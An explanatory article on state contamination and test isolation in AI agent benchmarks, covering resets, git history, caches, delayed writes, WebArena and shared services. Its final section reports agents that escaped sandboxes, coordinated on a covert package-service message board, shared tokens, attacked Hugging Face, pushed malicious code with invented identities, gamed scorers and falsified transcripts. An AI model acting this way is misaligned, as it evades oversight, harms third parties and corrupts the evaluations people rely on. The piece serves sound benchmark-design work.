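# Test isolation and state contamination in benchmarks for AI agents

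## Cases, runs and the state of the environment

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files, click through websites or place orders instead of only replying in text. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tests. Each test gives the agent a job in a working computer system and checks whether the agent did it. The agent changes the system as it works, and test isolation means keeping the changes from one test away from every other test. State contamination occurs when isolation fails and changes left by an earlier test alter a later one, so that the later result reflects those changes as well as the agent.

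A *case* is one test in a benchmark, consisting of a request to the agent, a starting state for the system and a rule for scoring. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one case. The *harness* is the software that prepares the system, starts the agent, records its actions and collects the score. The *grader*, usually a program but sometimes another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "task" for case and "trial" for run. It also distinguishes the evaluation harness from the agent harness, which is the software around a model that lets it act. Many papers use "harness" alone to mean the agent harness, including *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a measurement system for agents.

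*Environment state* is everything in the test system that a run can read or change. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop and mobile systems, reports that agents working through a graphical interface routinely modify accounts, settings and application caches as well as files. On a command line, earlier work can also change the installed packages, configuration and running processes. *SWE-Residual* (2026) deliberately starts agents from another agent's unfinished work, so it saves the running processes and command history along with the file system.

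For each run in *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of macOS tasks, the harness starts a fresh virtual machine, which is ready within 30 seconds. A setup script creates whatever the case needs, such as files, open applications or database entries. The agent then receives its instruction and works until it signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. A script checks the final state of the machine and returns pass or fail, and the harness then discards all changes to the machine. This reset is meant to give the next run a *clean start*, with nothing left by earlier runs.

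### A shop with five orders

Suppose a benchmark contains a small web shop whose database holds five orders, numbered 1 to 5. In case A, the agent must delete the newest order, and the grader checks that order 5 is gone. In case B, the agent must report the number of orders, and the expected answer is 5. The harness runs A and then B on the same database without resetting it. The agent deletes order 5 and passes A. It then counts four orders, replies "4" and fails B, although it did both tasks correctly.

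If case B had run first, the same agent would have passed both cases. Case B is *order-dependent*, meaning its result changes with the cases that ran before it. Order dependence also affects comparisons between agents, though less obviously. Suppose a second agent counts correctly but cannot work out how to delete an order, and a third deletes correctly but answers "5" to case B without checking.

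| Agent | Reset between runs | A then B, no reset | B then A, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes and counts correctly | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Counts correctly, cannot delete | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Deletes correctly, answers "5" without looking | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With A first and no reset, the fully competent agent ties with the one that cannot delete and loses to the one that never opened the list. Its own success in A is what spoils B. (The guesser's perfect score after a reset is a separate weakness of case B, which a lucky number can satisfy.)

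State left over from an earlier run can also raise a score. Evaluators often run each case several times because an agent's behaviour varies between attempts. On the second run of case A, order 5 is already missing, so the grader passes an agent that does nothing. An agent that does the task correctly now deletes order 4 and also passes, unless the grader compares the whole database with the four orders it expects. That grader would fail the agent for deleting order 4 but still pass one that does nothing.

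*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) says that a case has *task validity* if an agent can solve it when, and only when, the agent has the ability the case is meant to test. Case B lacks task validity when it runs after case A, because an agent that can count fails it. Case A lacks it on the second run, because an agent that has deleted nothing passes. The paper's checklist for benchmark builders therefore includes clearing old data and state before each new task.

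A more careful grader solves only part of the problem. The pipeline in *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, evaluates each target condition on the starting state and revises any that already holds there. That would catch a case A written for a shop with no order 5. It would not catch the second run, because the specified starting state is fine but the run does not begin from it. Computing the expected answer instead of storing it does not help much either. Some graders in *I-PTC* (2026), which tests ways for agents to call tools, recompute the right answer from the case's initial configuration. For the shop, that configuration lists five orders, so the recomputed answer is still 5 and the agent that says 4 still fails. A grader could count the orders in the live database when the run begins, and then 4 would pass. But the agent would be taking a different test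 from the one the benchmark's author wrote, and two agents with different histories would be taking different tests from each other. This hardly matters in the shop, since counting four orders is about as hard as counting five, but it could matter a lot in a code repository that an earlier run has half repaired.

### The same point in symbols

Write qᵢ for the request in case i, S₀ for the specified starting state and Vᵢ for the grader. Let F(q, S) be the final state that the agent produces when it works on request q from state S, counting its reply as part of that state. If the harness restores S₀ before every run, the result of case i is

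rᵢ = Vᵢ(F(qᵢ, S₀)).

No other case appears in the expression. Without a reset, each run starts from whatever the previous run left:

Sᵢ = F(qᵢ, Sᵢ₋₁) and rᵢ = Vᵢ(Sᵢ).

Substituting backwards gives, for the third case in a sequence,

r₃ = V₃(F(q₃, F(q₂, F(q₁, S₀)))).

The result now depends on every earlier request, their order and what the agent did with each. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so F is random, and the same agent may leave a different Sᵢ₋₁ for case i each time it runs the same sequence. In the shop example, S₀ holds five orders and S₁ holds four, but the grader for case B still checks for 5.

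Most benchmarks give each case its own starting state, so S₀ should strictly have the index i too, but this does not change the argument. Even when a run depends on earlier runs in the formula, that dependence may not affect its score. If case B had asked for the shop's opening hours, the missing order would have made no difference. Carryover matters when an earlier run has changed something that the later agent reads or the later grader checks.

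*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes graders automatically, uses nearly the same notation for a single run and lists what these graders receive on each of several benchmarks. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the grader receives the conversation and the database from both before and after the run. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, it receives only the patched code, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, it receives only the final files. A grader that receives both the initial and final states could in principle detect that a run began with four orders, but one that receives only the final state cannot determine which run produced what it finds.

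### Why question-and-answer benchmarks rarely have the problem

In an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, the model receives a question and returns text, which a grader compares with a reference answer. Because the model has nothing to write to, the state drops out of the formula, leaving rᵢ = Vᵢ(F(qᵢ)), and the questions can go in any order. In AlphaDiana, a model that answers directly therefore needs no sandbox (a sealed-off machine for the agent to work in), whereas an agent with tools does. Zhou and colleagues hold that any such sandbox must provide a reset, because agents create files, install packages and cache results, and a later task that inherits these becomes order-dependent.

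Repeated attempts can be treated as independent only if nothing persists between them, and even a question-and-answer test can fail this condition. Zhou and colleagues tested agents that keep a memory of past work on AIME 26, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, giving them each problem four times. In one condition, the memory persisted across the four attempts, so later attempts could reuse earlier solutions and the four no longer counted as independent. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses a single pass for stateless runs, which by construction do not depend on order. For systems that carry state forward, it repeats the whole sequence, shuffling the order where the task allows.

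### Leaked answers are a different fault

"Contamination" in AI testing usually means that the model's training data included benchmark questions or answers. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This problem is unrelated to what an earlier run left on a machine.

A newer fault is closer to state contamination and easier to confuse with it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described it in November 2025 and called it *solution contamination*. During the test, the agent reaches information that the evaluator did not mean to provide and that would not exist in the real situation. SWE-bench Verified is the standard example. Developers have already fixed its bugs, and a repository's history can include commits (saved changes) made after the point in time the case represents, so an agent that searches the history may find the fix.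 CAISI searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had read future commits, though never the official fix for the bug it was working on. In two of 498 cases, OpenAI's o3, which had internet access, solved the bug after looking up a newer version of the code. In a separate set of hacking challenges, agents found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

The symbols distinguish these faults. Leaked training data changes F, the agent itself. A reachable solution is in S₀, or on the internet, before any run begins. With state contamination, run i starts from Sᵢ₋₁ instead of S₀. Each fault therefore needs its own remedy. A perfect reset restores all of S₀ before every run, including the future commits. The measures CAISI lists against reachable solutions include running coding tests fully offline and removing repository histories, but neither would restore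 order 5 to the shop. Running the case alone on a freshly prepared system helps tell the faults apart, because it removes anything an earlier run left behind but not leaked training data or reachable solutions.

The agent's behaviour may look identical whether the information it exploits came from an earlier run or was already in the benchmark. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous trials (git is the standard tool for recording changes to code). Reading future commits on SWE-bench Verified is the same behaviour, but in Anthropic's tests the useful commits came from earlier runs, so this was state contamination and a clean start would have removed it. Some cases are harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, which failed to clear the correct answers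 from the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them by looking outside its own area. They classify this as leftover state, although it came from the benchmark's own answers and not from another agent's run.

### Final results and separate runs

The formulas assume that the state has settled by the time the grader reads it, but real systems often take longer. A shop may acknowledge a deletion at once and carry it out a second later, after the agent has finished and the grader has read the state. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that stopping the agent therefore establishes less than evaluators tend to assume, and set out two conditions a score must meet before it counts as a final result from a separate run.

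*Outcome finality* holds when later events can no longer change the claimed result. *Cross-unit separation* holds when earlier runs cannot change the relevant conditions of later ones. A unit is whatever the analysis counts as one observation, normally a run. Either property can hold without the other, although evaluators tend to handle both in a single clean-up step.

The original shop example has finality without separation. The deletion in case A is complete and permanent when the grader checks, so the pass is final, but the next run still finds four orders. The reverse can happen if each run has its own copy of the shop and the shop puts deletions in a queue. The grader checks case A while the deletion is waiting, sees five orders and records a failure, and order 5 disappears a moment later. Case B is unaffected because it runs on its own copy, but the recorded failure in A is wrong if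 the question was whether the agent got the order deleted.

Whether a recorded failure is final depends on the outcome being scored. "Deleted by the time the agent stopped" and "deleted within 24 hours" are different outcomes, and the recorded failure is correct and final for the first. Casheekar and Tangirala want evaluators to declare in advance the outcome and the period over which they judge it. The separation condition concerns only effects that travel from one run into another. Two runs by the same model will tend to fail on the same sorts of problem, but that correlation doesn't breach the condition.

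If the evaluator lacks evidence that the state is final, they can wait for the operation to finish, cancel it and confirm the cancellation, or report the case as unresolved. If they lack evidence that the runs are separate, they can isolate the runs and verify the isolation, or stop counting them as separate observations, for instance by treating A and B as one. Some test systems meet both conditions by design, such as a simulator that completes every action before it replies and restores all the relevant state before the next run.

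Elsewhere the two conditions can interact, as Casheekar and Tangirala also showed by replaying fixed agent actions against a service that applied its writes late. Suppose the harness resets the shop to five orders while the deletion from case A is still in the queue. A check right after the reset finds all five orders, but the service then applies the old deletion, so case B starts with four.

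## How one run changes the next inside the test environment

The queued deletion survives the reset because the harness restores the database but not the queue. Most carryover inside an evaluator's own systems follows this pattern. The agent changes state in several places, the cleanup resets only some of them, and the next run reads from one that wasn't reset.

### Records, settings, files and software

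Changed records are the most familiar trace of an earlier run. An agent closes a support ticket, edits a price or switches an account to another language, and the next agent sees the change on the application's ordinary pages, with no sign that it is left over. Web harnesses often open a new browser context, a window with its own cookies and tabs, for each run. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out in a comparison of public benchmarks that separate contexts do not create separate databases. In the WebArena setup it describes, every context leads to the same sites and accounts. τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, rebuilds its retail data for each run, and two calls to its loader produced two independent copies.

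Another kind of partial cleanup reverses only the changes the case's author expected. WorkArena, a benchmark of office work on company software, has setup and teardown steps that cover the resources created for each case, according to Casheekar and Tangirala. If an agent edits the wrong ticket, this kind of cleanup could leave that edit in place.

An agent working on a command line leaves behind scripts, logs and half-written solutions, and it installs packages. The next agent may find a draft in the folder and copy it or be misled by it. It may also run a program that works only because an earlier run installed a missing library, which makes a case about setting up software much easier. Deleting the working folder removes the drafts, but package managers and many configuration tools usually make changes elsewhere on the machine. How much the harness has to restore depends on the benchmark.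 In *SWE-Residual*, the starting state is the code repository for one set of cases and the entire machine for the Terminal-Bench cases. Restoring the repository alone is enough for the first set only if agents cannot write anywhere else that affects later runs.

Files can collide on the grader's side too. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* found that attempts at the same case shared an output folder in a scoring setup for SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. The result files had different names, but one attempt could still overwrite another's. Giving the agent a fresh machine doesn't prevent this, because the folder belongs to the grader.

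### Version-control history

Git stores every commit in a hidden folder beside the working files. Suppose the first run commits a bug fix, and the harness then checks out the original version of the code. The working files now match the specified starting state, so a file-by-file comparison shows no difference. But the fix is still in the hidden folder, and the next agent can read it with an ordinary command that lists past commits. Deleting the branch that held the fix may not remove it, since git normally keeps unattached commits for a while so that developers can recover from mistakes.

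This is how Claude gained its unfair advantage from earlier runs in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic offers it as an example of shared state raising scores, when engineers might expect only failures. It doesn't report the number of tasks or the size of the gain, so the example shows that a capable agent will use the history, but not how much this raises its score. Evaluators also can't count on agents to ignore the history, because reading it is normal practice for anyone who joins a project halfway through.

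### Browser sessions, caches and stored memory

A login cookie identifies a session that the server keeps. WebArena's original harness logs in to each site once and saves the cookies for later runs. If an agent signs out or changes the password, a later run may open on a login page instead of the page the task's author intended. Deleting the cookies and logging in again doesn't clear the data that the server stores with the account, so items that an earlier agent added to a shopping basket are still there.

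Even after a correct database restore, the agent can see old data from caches, which keep copies of earlier answers to save time. For example, the database may hold five orders again, but the site serves a page stored before the restore that shows four. Restarting the site's software would clear some caches but not others, such as those in the browser or in a separate caching server.

Some agents keep notes from one job to the next. These notes are usually stored with the agent's own software, so they remain after the harness discards the test machine, and the next run receives them as part of its instructions. The memory condition in the AIME test by Zhou and colleagues connected repeated attempts in this way. Wiping the agent's memory does not remove any copy of the notes that the agent has saved on the test machine.

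### Programs still running

An agent that builds a website often starts a server to test it, and the server may keep running after the agent stops. The next agent then finds the port occupied, or unknowingly tests the old server instead of its own code. Worse, a background job can rewrite a file after the harness has restored it.

Restoring the disk misses all of this, because a running program also keeps state in the machine's memory. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes a way to copy whole workspaces while training agents, likewise notes that copying files alone does not capture the state of live applications. Restarting the applications and repeating the agent's calls may not recreate that state, since timing, background activity or a remote reply may change the result. Evaluators do not always state how they handle running programs. In RE-Bench, which gives agents AI research problems,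 agents can start long computations, but Casheekar and Tangirala found no public account of what happens to live processes when the time runs out.

### Automatic retries

Large test runs often break because servers stop responding, libraries contain bugs and model providers limit the number of requests. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, therefore built their harness to relaunch failed tasks up to three times. This is sensible, but a technical failure can occur after the agent has already changed the test environment.

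Suppose a test case requires the agent to post one comment on a forum. The agent posts it, but the connection to the model fails before the agent can report that it has finished. The harness records an error and restarts the case. On the second attempt, the agent finds the comment already there and either posts a duplicate or concludes that there is nothing to do. Neither behaviour is a fair test of whether the agent can post a comment, so the harness needs to restore the forum before it retries.

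A harness that resets the environment well between cases can still let a failed attempt affect its retry, if it treats the retry as a continuation of the same case. Changes left by the failed attempt are more likely to matter than those left by an unrelated case, because the failed attempt was working on the records the retry needs. Timeouts produce more of these failed attempts. AgentLab, the companion software that launches these experiments, can cancel tasks that exceed a time limit, but this does not undo what the agent did to the site.

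### Delayed writes

A delayed write, such as the shop's queued deletion, can reach the next run after that run has passed all its starting checks. To isolate this route, Casheekar and Tangirala replaced the model with a program that replayed fixed tool calls. They used tasks and tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Every run received fresh task state, but a local web service kept its own state between runs and applied each write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds.

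In each pair of runs, run A sent the service a request to write a value and stopped. Run B then set the service to B's own starting value, and passed if that value was still there at scoring. Because the tool calls never varied, B could fail only if A's write had replaced the value. The researchers ran each of five schedules ten times at each of the four delays, for 200 pairs per condition.

| Condition | Treatment of the service's state | Pairs in which A changed B |
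|---|---|---|
| Shared state | A and B use the same stored value | 150 of 200 |
| Separate namespaces | A and B store their values under different keys | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset | The harness waits for A's write to finish, restores B's starting value and checks it | 0 of 200 |
| No write | A requests no write | 0 of 200 |
| Reversed order | B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

The 150 affected pairs are all the pairs with a delay above zero. In each of them, B set its starting value and A's write then overwrote it. In the 50 pairs with zero delay, A's write finished before B began, so B's setup, which replaces only that value, overwrote it. If A had changed something that B reads but does not initialise, an instant write would presumably have done as much harm as a late one. Reversing the order protects B because B is scored before A makes any request.

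The result of 150 out of 200 depends on the delays the researchers chose, so it does not establish a general contamination rate of 75%. They used four delays, three of them above zero, and the service behaved the same way every time. With nine delays above zero and one at zero, the same mechanism would probably have produced 90%. The repetitions confirm that the timing was stable, but they are not a sample of real benchmarks, whose services may finish every write immediately or take minutes. The comparison between conditions is more informative because the tool calls and delays were fixed, so only the treatment of the service's state determined whether A reached B.

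The same service also produced misleading results for run A. A succeeded in 50 of 200 trials when scored as soon as it stopped, but in all 200 when scored after the writes finished. When the harness cancelled the 150 pending writes and confirmed the cancellation, those runs became genuine failures. With a control service that finished each write before replying, early and late scoring agreed in all 600 trials. Casheekar and Tangirala also counted each connected pair of runs as one observation, which reduced 400 rows of results to 200. A still changed B in 150 pairs, but the analysis no longer treated the two runs as separate evidence.

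### WebArena's one copy of each site

*WebArena* (2023), a benchmark researchers have used for years, shows several of these routes. It gives agents working imitations of a shop, the shop's admin panel, a forum and a code-hosting site, among others. Its builders hosted the sites themselves because live websites block automated visitors and change without notice, which makes it hard to compare agents tested months apart. Self-hosting prevented outside changes, but the agents could still change the sites.

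WebArena has 812 cases. According to the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *webarena* reproduces, users should reset the environment after evaluating all 812, so the last case may start from sites that 811 earlier runs have used. Many of those runs only read pages, but small changes can affect some cases. One case asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The expected count for January is 12, according to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a later version of the benchmark. If an earlier agent had cancelled a January order, the next agent could correctly count 11 and be marked wrong.

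AgentLab's documentation gives an example in which an agent working on task 323 could alter the site and make task 201 impossible. To limit such damage, BrowserGym, the library that connects agents to WebArena and other benchmarks, ships with a dependency graph. AgentLab's code represents the graph as a dictionary that maps each task number to a list of the tasks it depends on. If the entry for 323 lists 201, the scheduler holds 323 back until the run of 201 has ended. Tasks with empty lists can start immediately, and the others can start once every task on their lists has ended. The result is a partial order, which fixes the sequence for some pairs of tasks and lets the others run in either order or at the same time.

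This protection slows testing down. Agents spend most of their time waiting for a model or a website to respond, so Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues could normally run up to 20 cases at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large server. On WebArena and its image-based counterpart, VisualWebArena, the graph reduces this to between 2 and 4. All the cases share one copy of each site, so those that might affect one another are arranged in chains, and only one case in each chain can run at a time. Adding workers does not help. If the longest chain has L cases and every case takes equally long, WebArena's 812 cases need at least L rounds. The average number running at once therefore cannot exceed 812/L, so a chain of 203 cases would limit it to 4.

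The graph changes the order of the cases but does not restore the environment's state between them. Case i still starts from Sᵢ₋₁, the state left by the cases before it, and the graph only influences which cases those are. Running 201 before 323 works because 323 damages 201 but 201 does not damage 323. If two cases damaged each other, no order would work, because each would have to run before the other.

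The dependency graph also covers only the damage that someone foresaw. An agent that misreads its request may delete a project unrelated to its case, and the graph will not account for that. Agents that make different mistakes leave the sites in different states, even when they run the cases in the same order. Retries are a problem too, because a relaunched case depends on what its failed attempt changed. Evaluators can switch the dependencies off to run more cases at once. AgentLab's documentation estimates that this might reduce performance by 1–2%, but it does not describe an experiment behind the figure.

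BrowserGym does better between agents because it restores the sites before the next agent begins, so one agent's edits, such as a changed user profile, do not reach another. This protection depends on how the evaluator has hosted the sites, because BrowserGym's WebArena package makes the full reset optional. The graph is the main protection within a single agent's pass through the benchmark.

Researchers still run WebArena cases without restoring the sites after each one. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), which tests agents that adapt as they work, runs 108 WebArena cases in each of three rounds and restores the sites only between rounds. Forty of those cases use the shop, so the last of them in a round may follow 39 others on the same site. The researchers shuffle the cases within each round and use the same order for every run, which makes the comparison fairer but does not give each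 case a clean start. In the same paper, the phone benchmark MobileWorld restores the device before every task.

### What WebArena-Verified changed

WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's later version, keeps the original sites but revises nearly everything else in the benchmark. ServiceNow reviewed every case, reference answer and grader. It also switched much of the scoring to use a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, along with a structured answer from the agent, so evaluators can score a run when the site is unavailable.

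The developers present grading from a recording mainly as a gain in reproducibility, but it also prevents one way that leftovers from earlier runs can raise a score. Suppose an agent is asked to delete order 5 from the example shop, but an earlier run has already deleted it. If the agent does nothing, a grader that checks only the database passes it, while one that looks for the deletion request in the recording fails it. An agent that reads an altered site will still give an answer that is right for that site and wrong for the benchmark, and rescoring the recording cannot show what the agent would have done on a clean site. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on the new version, also describes checking the backend state for tasks that change something, and such a check can still pick up changes made by earlier runs.

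The new version also makes clean starts more practical. ServiceNow's *Environments* gives shorter reset times as one reason for building smaller copies of the sites, and in a later release ServiceNow reduced the shop from 117 GB to 13.3 GB and the forum from 107 GB to 8.41 GB. An evaluator can now stop and remove a site with one command and start a new copy with another, but might not do so between cases. Parallel work is also still limited. AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified*, a 2026 registry entry for software that runs the benchmark, allows at most four cases at once.

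### Limits that all runs share

Runs can also fail together when none of them has left anything behind. If the test machines have too little memory for a case, every run of it crashes, in any order and even after a perfect reset. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations counts such runs as not independent, because the same factor affects them all. Under Casheekar and Tangirala's narrower definition they can still be separate, since no run affects another. Both usages are reasonable. Unlike with leftover state, cleaning the machine does not help, and the evaluator has to change the memory limit or at least report it.

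The effect can be large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the cases the same. Under the strictest setting, each container (an isolated environment for one run) received exactly the memory and processor capacity that the benchmark recommends, and the system killed any container that went over. The most generous setting had no cap, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher, a difference unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01).

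Fewer crashes explain only part of the gap. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but the success rate did not change by more than noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no cap, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let agents use methods that they could not use before.

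One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install many data-science libraries, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which approach scores well. Anthropic found a weaker version of the same pattern on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems, each run ten times, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

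These figures measure the effect of machine limits, not state contamination, though the two can look alike in a log. A program still running from an earlier run may use up the memory that the next run needs, and the next run then crashes just as it would under a tight limit. Repeating the case on a fresh machine with the same limit shows the cause of the crashes, because they stop only if a leftover program caused them.

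## Carryover through shared services and the open internet

Starting each run on a fresh machine discards the files and programs left by earlier runs, but it doesn't undo changes those runs made on outside services. Suppose a test case requires the agent to publish a small program on a public code-hosting site. The agent opens an account, uploads the program and posts a note about how it works. The harness then destroys the container and gives the next run a new one, but the account, program and note remain on the site. If the next agent searches the web for help with the same case, it may find them.

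In symbols, the state S now has two parts: L, the local part inside the container, and E, everything outside that the agent can reach. A new container restores L₀ and leaves E alone, so the result of case i is

rᵢ = Vᵢ(F(qᵢ, (L₀, Eᵢ₋₁))).

Every earlier run can still affect the result through Eᵢ₋₁. People unconnected to the benchmark also change E, for instance by editing a page or releasing a new version of a package, but those changes don't count as carryover.

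Evaluators often run many cases at once, and Eᵢ₋₁ is then a simplification, because another agent can change E during run i. Agents running at the same time can also influence each other, as when one asks a question and another answers it. Running the cases one after the other would prevent this exchange, but a later agent could still read whatever an earlier one had posted. Agents can also leave traces without posting anything. For example, a package service may keep a copy of whatever an agent downloads, and a website's search box may suggest one visitor's query to the next.

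Sandboxes don't necessarily prevent carryover, because their main purpose is to protect the evaluator's other machines. According to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which presents the software that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test advanced models, the institute runs agents' tool calls in a sandbox to limit their access to external systems. If two sandboxes allow access to the same website, the agents inside can affect each other through it even when both sandboxes work as designed.

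### Accounts and messages left on GitHub

This happened in July 2026 while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models, each run in a virtual machine deliberately connected to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

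| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another finding matters more for test isolation. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these.

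At least one leftover passed between models from different companies. OpenAI (2026), describing tests by outside evaluators, says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. This was part of one of the model's two unsanctioned actions. In the other, the model made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, and OpenAI doesn't mention a borrowed token. So one of the two actions depended on an earlier run, at least in the form it took. The model might have found another way without the token, but a run in which the token was available can't show whether it would have.

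The table therefore overstates how much separate evidence there is. AISI says that the 19 actions were not 19 separate incidents and that most belonged to one sustained line of activity, which matters when calculating a rate of misbehaviour from them. The comparison between models is also affected, because AISI could not restore GitHub between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the way BrowserGym can restore WebArena's sites between agents. The table counts unsanctioned actions rather than scores, so it does not show whether what earlier runs left behind helped any agent solve a range.

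The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The delay gave the agents time to build on one another's work. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and GitHub later helped AISI remove what the agents had left.

### Messages through a package service

Agents in separate runs can also make contact inside a company's own network. Earlier the same month, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

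On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all installed packages through one internal service. METR understands that this service was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents noticed traces of others at work, and the minimal permissions they had for installing packages were enough to leave messages. The agents that went looking were trying to find a way to cheat, and they had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake.

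One agent set up the main message board that evening. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of those agents joined too. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The later agents had new sandboxes but could still receive earlier agents' work. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, and the founder gave it a dossier of its own work so far. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, so their runs were not independent.

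Carryover could also lower a run's chance of success. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would be useful to other agents. If such a run failed, its score partly reflected the help the agent had given. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, METR found nine agents that had received assignments from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries.

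Shared answers affected even agents that never submitted them. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the expected answer to any of their tasks. They believed, wrongly as far as METR knows, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer and disqualify any agent that had seen it too early. So they sometimes warned newcomers not to look, and spent much of their effort making answers look legitimate. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's summary, the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet access in the process.

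METR's evidence is extensive but has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

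The larger limitation for carryover is that METR studied only agents that had used the board and did not compare them with agents that had the same tasks but never found it. Its figures therefore show that about 1,200 runs were not separate, but not how much any benchmark score changed as a result.

### Limiting what a run can reach

The easiest measure is to tell agents what is off limits. AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not specify how they could use the internet, which AISI counts among the likely causes of the activity. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of it but would not have guaranteed separation, since agents in the OpenAI incident recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

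Ensuring that cases are solvable should also help. Impossible tasks drove much of the early activity at OpenAI, and in several AISI runs a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. AISI is adding checks for this. But its agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so solvable tasks should reduce this behavior but not eliminate it.

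Network permissions are more reliable because they do not depend on the agent's cooperation. They usually list the addresses the container can contact and block everything else. If a case needs only a few downloads, the list can be short and exclude public forums, so the agent cannot leave messages there.

Even a short list of permitted services fails if one of them is shared and accepts changes. OpenAI's agents began with a service they had good reason to use. On the public internet, the same site often hosts both the tools an agent needs and a place to post, so a rule based on the site's address has to allow both or neither. A finer rule can allow downloads and refuse uploads, but a page request may also change something on the server, even if only a cache or a counter. An evaluator can test a particular service by making a request from one container and checking whether any trace of it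 is visible from another.

The internet block may also be missing. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran hacking challenges that it meant to keep offline, and told the models they had no internet access. OpenAI reports that a configuration mistake connected them anyway. The fictional target in one challenge happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to that one evaluation scenario. A harness can't rebuild someone else's website between runs as it can a simulated target, so a second run that reached the same site would have found whatever the first had changed. Trying to contact an outside address from inside the container before the agent starts would catch this kind of mistake.

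If the agent needs to log in to a live service, the evaluator can give each run a disposable account and close it afterwards. This works well for private state such as drafts, settings and shopping baskets. Separate namespaces kept runs apart in a similar way in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, but those runs never read each other's keys. A real agent can read anything another account has published, including a password or token.

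If two runs overlap, the second can also use the first one's token before the harness closes the account and revokes it. The harness can't close accounts it doesn't know about, and at AISI the agents had opened some of their own. Many services limit sign-ups or requests from one network address, so twenty runs behind the same address can use up a shared allowance even if each has its own account. The last of them may fail for that reason alone.

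### Copies, recordings and simulations

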